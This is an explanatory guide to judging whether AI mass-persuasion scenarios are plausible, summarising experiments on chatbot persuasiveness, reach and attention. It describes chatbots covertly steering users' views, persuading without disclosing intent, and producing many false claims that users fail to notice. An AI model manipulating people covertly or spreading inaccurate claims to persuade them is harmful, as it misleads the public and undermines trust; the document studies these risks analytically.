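# How to judge whether an AI mass-persuasion scenario is plausible or speculative

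## What a mass-persuasion scenario claims and how to state it so that it can be tested

Mass persuasion means trying to change what large numbers of people believe or do, whether by advertising, election campaigns, news coverage or state propaganda. Artificial intelligence (AI) became part of the subject with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can hold separate conversations with millions of people at once and answer each person's objections, whereas a television advertisement presents the same argument to every viewer. This raises the worry that whoever directs such a system could shift the opinions of a whole population, perhaps so far that people no longer trust news or evidence at all.

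Company heads and regulators worry about AI mass persuasion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, counts years of personalised propaganda among the tools autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that providers must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code defines harmful manipulation as a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, as quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD)'s *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025).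 EPD wanted the Code to list concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that, on the evidence so far, AI systems in experiments are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views, though evidence from real-world settings remains limited. They also write that the spread of manipulative content could erode public trust in information systems, but they do not quantify that possibility.

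### Six things to name

No observation could contradict the claim "AI could manipulate the public", because it specifies neither a minimum size for the change nor a deadline. A testable version has to specify the actor, the audience, the belief or behaviour, the size of the change, the deadline and the opposition.

The actor matters because a political campaign must first win people's attention, while the owner of a popular chatbot already has it. The audience matters because the effect on a country depends on the share of its people the chatbot reaches. If a chatbot moves the people it talks to by ten points, and it talks to one person in a hundred, the national average moves by a tenth of a point.

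Persuasion can affect people's beliefs and their behaviour differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions under their own names or to give money to a cause. The effects on behaviour showed no correlation with the effects on attitudes, so a scenario about votes cannot simply rely on an estimate of how much AI changes opinions. The political scientist John Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, draws a similar lesson from Gabriel Lenz's research on American voters. Party leaders can persuade their supporters to adopt a position on a major issue, but the supporters give that position little weight when they vote.

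A claim about the size of an effect needs to state both the unit and the outcome measured. Bengio and colleagues tabulate a 40-point rise in participants' error rate when an AI tried to make them err, a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories, and a 12-point change on policy issues. All three are in percentage points, but they measure different outcomes, so it would make no sense to rank them. The deadline matters because a change of mind that wears off before polling day doesn't help a campaign. Almost any attempt to persuade a population will also meet opposition, for example from a rival party, a newspaper or another AI.

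Three scenarios, ordered from least to most ambitious, serve as test cases from here on. In Scenario A, a campaign uses AI conversations to shift a close election by one point. In Scenario B, whoever controls a popular chatbot covertly shifts its users' views on one issue. In Scenario C, an AI leads a population to stop trusting news and evidence in general. The sizes and deadlines given for B and C are assumptions, because people who raise these fears seldom supply any. Readers can substitute their own, but each scenario needs a size and a deadline.

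| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A party or an outside group | The company behind the chatbot, or someone with power over it | An AI system, with or without a human director |
| Audience | Everyone who votes in one national election | The chatbot's regular users | All adults in a country |
| Belief or behaviour | Vote choice | Stated view on one policy | Readiness to believe any news source or published evidence |
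| Size | One candidate's share of the vote rises by 1 percentage point | Support for the policy rises by 5 percentage points | Most adults stop changing their minds in response to such sources |
| Deadline | Election day | One year | Five years |
| Opposition | A rival campaign with the same tools, and the press | Researchers, journalists and competitors who may notice the tilt | Every institution that depends on trust |

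The step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B, because C requires a change in how people judge claims of every kind. An actor could succeed at B on several issues without coming close to causing that change.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first receives a message, meaning they come across it and take it in, and then accepts or rejects it. Reception depends on how intense the message is and how closely the person follows politics. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits the person's existing values, and people who follow politics closely should be better at noticing when it does not. On this account, they are easier to reach than less attentive people but harder to move against their own leanings.

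Zaller's full model also includes a component he calls sampling. People rarely hold a fixed opinion on a specific issue. When a pollster asks, they build an answer from whatever ideas are most salient at that moment. If so, a survey question asked minutes after a chatbot's arguments may partly record what is fresh in the mind.

The division into steps has held up better than the theory about who resists. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested Zaller's account on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Interviewers questioned 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception roughly matched Zaller's prediction, as 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. His prediction about acceptance failed.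 Among people who had received the messages, the highly aware were no more likely than others to form an opinion in line with their leanings. Zaller still defends the core of the model, though he now thinks his book understated the opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. This section uses only the division into steps, which the Canadian result leaves intact, because people must still receive a message before it can persuade them.

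Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply the two steps to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They point out that most earlier work measured only acceptance, because the researchers had already secured the participants' attention.

### How researchers measure an effect

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which message. With enough participants, the groups are similar in everything except the message, so the message caused any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce. The control group doesn't get the message and often gets a placebo, something irrelevant, in its place. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to watch an unrelated video, spend 30 to 60 seconds watching a human advocate argue for a policy,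 or chat about the policy with one of four AI models. Without a control group, researchers would attribute to the chatbot changes caused by the day's news or by asking the same question again.

That study is a survey experiment. Its participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they gave their views straight after the message. In a field experiment, people meet the message in ordinary life, such as on a doorstep or in a social media feed, and can ignore it. Survey experiments isolate a cause well. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, accept this but object that a chatbot is an odd thing to test this way, because its replies depend on what each participant types, so no two people receive quite the same treatment. The average effect is still real, but it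 is not the effect of a fixed message that somebody could send out again.

Researchers report results in several units. A percentage point is one unit on a scale from 0 to 100. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, the increase is 4 percentage points, or 10 percent of the earlier level. Researchers use the same unit for average scores on a 0-to-100 attitude scale, but those scores don't measure the share of people who support a policy. The average can rise by four points without anyone moving from opposition to support. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points.

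The effect found in a single experiment can look small or large depending on the unit used to report it. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It raised scores on an index of three immigration questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and it raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points.

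### From one person to a population

The steps combine into a working formula:

*Population-level effect = share reached × effect per person exposed × retention × share surviving opposition*

The share reached is the part of the target population that receives the message. The effect per person exposed is the average change among those people, measured against a control group. Retention is the fraction of that change still present at the deadline. The share surviving opposition is the fraction of the change left after opponents have answered. This last term has a precedent in *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991), which extended the two steps to citizens who receive two opposing streams of messages.

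Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people will vote. One million of them (10%) talk to a campaign's chatbot, which raises support for its candidate among them by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 people. By election day 40% of that gain remains, or 40,000 people, and the rival campaign wins back half of them. The campaign has gained 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. To gain the full point in Scenario A with the other values unchanged, its chatbot would have to talk to half the electorate. Because the values are multiplied together, the total effect is small if any one of them is near zero. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that, in practice, the share of people reached varies far more than the effect per person.

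Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation with real data. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 typed at least two statements in a conversation. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations. Multiplying that by the 5-point effect that remained a month later in the survey experiment gives about 57,000 votes, or about 0.04 percentage points across the 130 million. Even that figure depends on generous assumptions. The calculation ignores opposition and counts a changed view on a policy as a vote. It also applies the full effect found among paid participants on Prolific, though the researchers' transcripts suggested that these participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta.

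The formula fails in several situations, and the errors do not all run the same way.

The effect of a single conversation tells us little about the effect of repeated exposure. Later conversations might add to the effect, add nothing or irritate people, and the direction can differ between groups. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Repetition raised support for climate measures among people who were well disposed towards scientific authority and lowered it among those who were not.

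People also influence one another. Someone persuaded by a chatbot may then persuade a spouse, which would make the formula's figure too low, or the spouse may talk them out of it. In an experiment, persuaded participants may also pass the argument on to members of the control group, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small.

The formula can also be wrong when an actor targets swing groups. It multiplies averages, which is safe only if the people the actor reaches are about as movable as the people in the experiment. The 20,000 votes in the invented example would hardly affect the result if they were scattered across a country, but they could decide it if they all fell in a few evenly divided districts. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding up the results corrects for this, but it requires an effect size for each group. Zaller's account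 suggests a complication, because the voters who are easiest to move may be the ones who pay least attention.

Retention and opposition can also overlap. Participants who answer a follow-up survey after five weeks have spent that time hearing ordinary news and relatives who disagree with them, so the retention figure already includes the effect of some opposition. Subtracting that effect again would understate how much persuasion remains.

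### Measured, extrapolated, assumed

Each term of the formula is a link that a scenario needs, and some scenarios need additional links. Scenario B, for instance, also requires that the tilt stay hidden or keep working once people know of it. A link is *measured* if researchers have observed it under conditions close to those of the scenario. It is *extrapolated* if it extends a measurement only slightly, such as from five weeks to eight or from one wealthy democracy to another. Otherwise it is *assumed*.

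In the Meta calculation, the effect per person and its persistence for a month were measured in paid participants, while the absence of opposition is assumed. The response rate is harder to classify, but it is closer to assumed than to extrapolated. The calculation scales up from 8,253 people to 130 million, a factor of nearly 16,000, and the researchers call the resulting number of votes a possible upper bound because people may respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to others.

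In this reference, a scenario is *plausible* if every link it needs is measured or extrapolated at values large enough to produce the stated change. It is *speculative* if at least one decisive link is only assumed. This is stricter than ordinary usage, where "plausible" often means little more than "not absurd". A speculative scenario could still be true, and the grade does not settle who should bear the burden of proof while a measurement is missing. New experiments can change a scenario's grade.

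## Measuring how far an AI moves the people who talk to it

The effect per person exposed is the most thoroughly measured of the four terms in the formula. Since late 2024, researchers have had tens of thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots and report their views before and after. The effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but the studies use different comparisons and units, so their headline numbers can't be compared directly.

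### What a sound measurement needs

The best control group for a chatbot study also has a conversation, because ten minutes with a polite, fluent program might make people more agreeable whatever the topic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject.

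Dropouts can also bias the results. If stubborn participants quit a conversation halfway, those who remain will be easier to persuade, on average, than the group that started. In the same experiments, 3.5% to 5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and in two of the four studies people matched with a human persuader left more often than the others. The AI's lead over humans stayed above zero when the researchers recalculated it using unfavourable assumptions about the missing people.

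A human comparison matters because a ten-point effect could mean that AI is unusually persuasive, or only that people change their minds easily on that issue. The models also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a very similar experiment with models from 2025 did find one.

Studies should measure the change in each participant's own view. Asking people how persuasive a text seems is easier, but it measures their judgment of the text. Someone who already favours a higher minimum wage may rate a good argument for it highly without changing their view, and someone whose view did change may resent the argument and rate it poorly. The experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* measured both separately. After a three-round conversation about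 an economic misconception, respondents answered the original question again, and only then rated how persuasive ChatGPT had been.

There is some indirect evidence that ratings mislead. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced an AI to write short, slow messages, it became less persuasive. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like but rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower, so a researcher would have reached opposite conclusions about its persuasiveness depending on which rating they used. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared 15 combinations of model and prompt. Opinions moved further with the combinations from which participants reported learning more (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), but reported learning had no detectable relation to how many people signed a petition (−0.15). Asking users how much they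 learned might therefore help a campaign choose a chatbot that changes opinions, but not one that collects signatures, so researchers need to measure behaviour directly.

### How large the immediate effect is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of data. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, which took about nine minutes. The average condition moved agreement by 9.4 points relative to the control group. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8 points.

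Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation moved people 2.9 points more than the message did with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Those percentages imply that the message alone moved people by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as conversation. That matters for any scenario in which attention is scarce, because people can read 200 words in a minute. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a three-point difference is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the bigger experiments deserve more weight here.

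Views of well-known politicians seem harder to shift than views of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited 2,306 citizens and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Trump supporters who met the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who met the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. One possible explanation is that American voters had already heard almost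 everything about Harris and Trump. A further experiment fits this explanation, because the effect reached double digits when the chatbot discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

Even the American figures look large next to the effects of ordinary campaigning. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the four points were measured on a preference scale rather than in votes.

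### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders in their 2026 experiments, which cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. A website matched participants at random, in real time, with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In the opinion studies, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes.

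The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at major international competitions and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

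| Human persuaders | Number | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models raised agreement by 13 to 14 points, depending on which studies one averages. Not one of the 275 individual amateurs and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI average. The coaching lasted eight hours and used a tool built around the AI that had beaten the debaters. They could practise against it, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what it would have written in their place. It improved their results by about one point, which is within the range of chance. (The 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within the coaching study. Measured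 the same way in the first study, the lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0.)

The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to human speed and length. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the best estimate of the AI's lead was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6. So in this setting the AI's lead came from fitting far more argument into the same conversation, not from arguing better than a champion debater at the same pace. Nobody running a persuasion campaign would have a reason to impose those limits, so the unrestricted figure is the relevant one for a scenario. The gap might still be narrower in practice, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting,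 which kept the humans from using prepared answers.

A campaign setting its budget would also want to know how a chatbot compares with an advertisement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, researchers ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In August 2025 the chatbots increased the share of people who supported lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead estimated the 5.9 from the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, adjusting for differences between the samples.

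A second round in November 2025 had no human arm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These pooled figures have wide uncertainty, although the models ranked in the same order on both issues. The models also did better when they argued for the more liberal position. But each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed, so the researchers didn't assign positions at random, and the difference may come from the participants rather than the models.

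The comparison with the video is also uneven, because the video took a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can therefore use the result to estimate what it could gain from a voter who is willing to talk for several minutes. But the result doesn't isolate what AI adds, and the contest with human persuaders in live text conversation is a much better test of that.

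### Points on a scale and people who switch sides

A 13-point rise in average agreement could mean that nobody changed sides, that 13% of people did, or that everybody did. Among a hundred people, the average rises by 13 points if they all move from 20 to 33, though every one of them still disagrees. It rises by the same amount if 13 people move from 0 to 100 while the other 87 stay put, or if all hundred move from 45 to 58 and so switch from disagreeing to agreeing.

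Hackenburg and colleagues counted how many people switched sides in their 2026 data. Among people who at first opposed the position under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. A headline writer could describe the same experiment as a 13-point shift or as the conversion of half of all opponents. It is easy to read too much into the second description, because a person who starts just below the midpoint needs only a small shift to count as having switched, and some people would have switched without any persuasion. The 16.5-percentage-point difference between AI and humans is more informative than the 48% alone.

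The benchmark of frontier models measures the share of people who express any support, grouping the other answers on its five-point scale as opposition or indifference. Its 20.3 points and the 13 points from the contest with debaters measure different quantities, so the larger number doesn't indicate a more persuasive chatbot.

For Scenario A, where a campaign wants one more percentage point of the vote, the closest measurement is how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre when the chatbots were allowed to use facts.

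The same supplementary data contain larger figures for the same conversations. People who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than people who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot. That gap combines movement in both directions, so it overstates what one campaign would gain from its own chatbot. The before-and-after figures avoid this problem, but without a neutral control group, they may include changes in people's answers that the chatbot didn't cause.

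Part of the American gain probably came from turnout. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher afterwards, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated theirs 2.6 points higher. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters were to vote. Most supporters had already put their likelihood at 100%, which left little room for an increase, and the gains were larger among people who had been less certain.

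### How information adds to persuasion, and what happens to accuracy

An operator who wants a more persuasive chatbot can change its instructions or train it further. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which the researchers report as a 27% improvement. Instructions based on psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising because people who worry about AI persuasion often name personalisation as the main danger.

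The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive by training one model to predict which replies would change minds, then having it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This lifted a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor with modest resources could do the same, and the safeguards on commercial chatbots would not prevent it. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in OpenAI's own later training, were 3.5 points apart.

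The researchers think the number of checkable factual claims the AI makes connects these results. In the 2025 data, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and claim counts accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation, but about 12 when limited to human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect.

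The explanation is plausible but uncertain. The speed limit changed message length, pace and the number of claims together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Some of the numbers also fit it poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have ended up with between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims and still did no better.

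Other experiments had mixed results. Lin and colleagues told some of their Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, and the gain in stated votes for Poilievre shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no significant difference for Carney, and in Poland no variation in strategy significantly changed the effect on vote choice. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* reused the fact-heavy instruction from the 2025 study word for word and found no overall benefit. The instruction appeared to help Claude and Grok somewhat, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In another model's ratings of the conversations, the prominence of sources and numbers was unrelated to opinion change, but suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were strongly related to it. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people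 who are already changing their minds. The safest reading is that a greater volume of argument helps on average, but that telling a model to use facts does not reliably produce it.

Chatbots have also been less accurate when they gave more information. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate overall. In one experiment, however, accuracy under the fact-heavy instruction fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. They also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed by 26.5 points, while getting about 30% of its claims wrong.

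The falsehoods do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers instructed a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. But participants in the 2026 experiments were almost unable to notice them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Whether the public ends up misinformed therefore depends mostly on who builds and instructs the chatbot.

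### From opinions to petitions and donations

Talking to an AI can change what people do as well as how they answer on a slider, though one might expect behaviour to be harder to change. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in September 2025, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The petitions came from organisations such as the Electoral Reform Society and the Woodland Trust. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

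The fact-heavy approach was among the most effective at raising support for the petition's cause but the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that let the model draw on every technique. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

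The chatbots' effects on opinions and on behaviour were not correlated across combinations of model and prompt, of which there were 15 in the first experiment and eight in the second. This doesn't tell us about individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. A moderate correlation could also easily have gone unnoticed, because there were so few data points and all eight approaches in the second experiment were within 7.5 points of one another on signing. Even so, nothing in these data suggests that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions would predict their effect on behaviour.

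One result, the AI's lead over human professionals, did carry over from opinion to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of the firm's canvassers, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

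The researchers describe this as more than three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the control group had only 341 people. The true figure for the canvassers could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 21.3 pence is also easy to misread, because it is a change in the average gift. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the AI's lead came from donors giving more. People also tend to be freer with a bonus they have just received than with their own money, and a pound is a small sum.

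### Who took part and what they were asked

Nearly everything known about immediate effects comes from paid survey experiments. In the 2026 contest with debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. Among those who remained, the AI's lead over humans was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. But these subgroups don't include people who would never open such a conversation or would close it after one line, and those people may be a large part of any electorate.

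The experimental conditions also differ from those in each scenario. The American voters in the experiment by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which resembles the openly partisan campaign chatbot in Scenario A much more than the hidden tilt in Scenario B. The participants in the petition study did not know, which is closer to Scenario B, but the chatbot raised the subject and stayed on it, whereas users in Scenario B would be asking for recipes or spreadsheet help. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and a doctor or friend arguing by text message might do better than either the debaters or the AI.

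The experiments also covered narrow topics. Each conversation concerned a single policy, candidate, petition or charity, and participants reported their views on it within minutes. A person can move 13 points on one policy and keep the rest of their outlook, including their opinion of the people who disagree with them. None of the experiments tried to change someone's mind on twenty related questions at once, or to replace one broad view of society with another. Scenario C lacks a more basic measurement, because none of the main outcomes was trust in newspapers, scientists or official statistics. The closest question was whether the partner a participant had just talked to had lied.

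## Estimating how many people an AI can reach and how long they will pay attention

Researchers have so far measured these effects in people they paid to have a conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people's attention, and most people give politics very little of it.

### Why reach usually matters more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who also worked on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, thinks research on digital persuasion has focused on the wrong quantity. His December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, starts with the first two terms of the formula, reach and the effect per person exposed. Both matter in principle, but reach varies much more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while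 the most persuasive messages are rarely tens or hundreds of times as persuasive as average ones. Averagely persuasive content with a huge audience therefore generally has more influence than highly persuasive content with a typical audience.

Reach can increase a video's total effect more than persuasiveness can, because a video can move each viewer only as far as complete agreement, while its audience can grow until everyone in the country has seen it. In an invented example, a typical video reaches 10,000 people and moves each of them by one point on a 100-point scale, for a total of 10,000 points. A second video with the same audience but three times the persuasiveness totals 30,000 points. A third is only as persuasive as the first but reaches a million people, so it totals a million points. To match it, the second video would have to move all 10,000 of its viewers by 100 points, from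 complete rejection to complete agreement.

The AI experiments support what Tappin says about persuasiveness. In the contest with human persuaders, AI was only about three times as persuasive as ordinary online workers. The most persuasive chatbot that Hackenburg and colleagues projected was a little more than twice as effective as a 200-word message. Audience sizes vary far more. Chen and colleagues' advertisement on Meta's platforms reached 8,253 people. In 2008 Barack Obama's campaign announced his running mate in a text message to 2.9 million people, according to Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024). That is about 350 times as many, but the comparison only illustrates the range, because the researchers deliberately bought a small audience.

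The argument is weaker when the ordinary alternative hardly works. By Vargiu and Nai's estimate, political advertising shifts so few votes that a chatbot could conceivably be ten times as persuasive. An advertisement would then have to reach more than ten times as many people as the chatbot to shift more votes, which isn't hard. Reach also matters less when a few people decide the outcome, as in a parliamentary committee.

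A more basic limit of the argument is that Tappin compares pieces of content with one another. If AI doubled the effect of every political message in a country, it would double their total influence, even though audience size would still explain most of the difference in influence between messages. So his argument is a good guide to which content deserves attention, but it doesn't show that more persuasive AI is harmless.

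Content that reaches millions of people usually gets only a few seconds of attention from each of them. A common mistake is to multiply an audience of that size by an effect measured in long conversations, which combines the reach of one kind of contact with the persuasiveness of another.

### How much attention people give when nobody pays them

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the 14-minute conversations in the contest with human persuaders, which typically had six exchanges, are "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context". They had made a similar point about their 2025 study, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, goes further in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), calling persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the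 difficult one.

Social media gives some idea of how scarce that attention is. Meta reported that political content made up about 6% of what Americans saw in Facebook's main feed in 2020, and less than 3% in a later analysis, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026). At the higher figure, someone who spent the same time on every item would have to scroll for about four hours to see 14 minutes of politics. At the lower figure, it would take nearly eight hours. Those 14 minutes would be split into short glimpses of many subjects from many sides. The figures are several years old and cover one platform, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

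Early attempts to start conversations with strangers went badly. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, had a company called Civox call voters with an AI voice. The program made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, but nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, Diemer said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*. Automation had removed the cost of dialling, but the campaign's obstacle was keeping people on the line. Even when Chen and colleagues offered a dollar on Meta's platforms, fewer than one viewer in a hundred entered a conversation.

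### What AI text messages reached in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns tried the same thing by text message. Companies give a chatbot campaign-approved material and instructions for talking to voters. A Republican strategist explained in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that in almost all cases a human still writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the recipient replies. One supplier, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026, but had about half that many by July. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the method was also adopted by Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

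The most useful numbers come from another supplier, Vector Political. By the end of October it counted more than 3 million texts and more than 35,000 conversations, as CBS News reported, so there was about one conversation for every 86 texts, or 1.2%. Suppose that each conversation had the full laboratory effect of 13 points, and that each text went to a different person:

*35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 × 13 points ≈ 0.15 points*

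On these assumptions, average agreement among everyone who got a text would move by about 0.15 points on a 100-point scale. This estimate doesn't measure changes in votes, and it doesn't account for the effect wearing off or the other side replying.

Vector Political sells the service and decides what counts as a conversation, so it has a commercial reason to count generously. Some of the conversations may not have involved persuasion, because campaigns also use the bots to find out what voters care about. According to CBS News, the bots try to change people's minds only in some cases.

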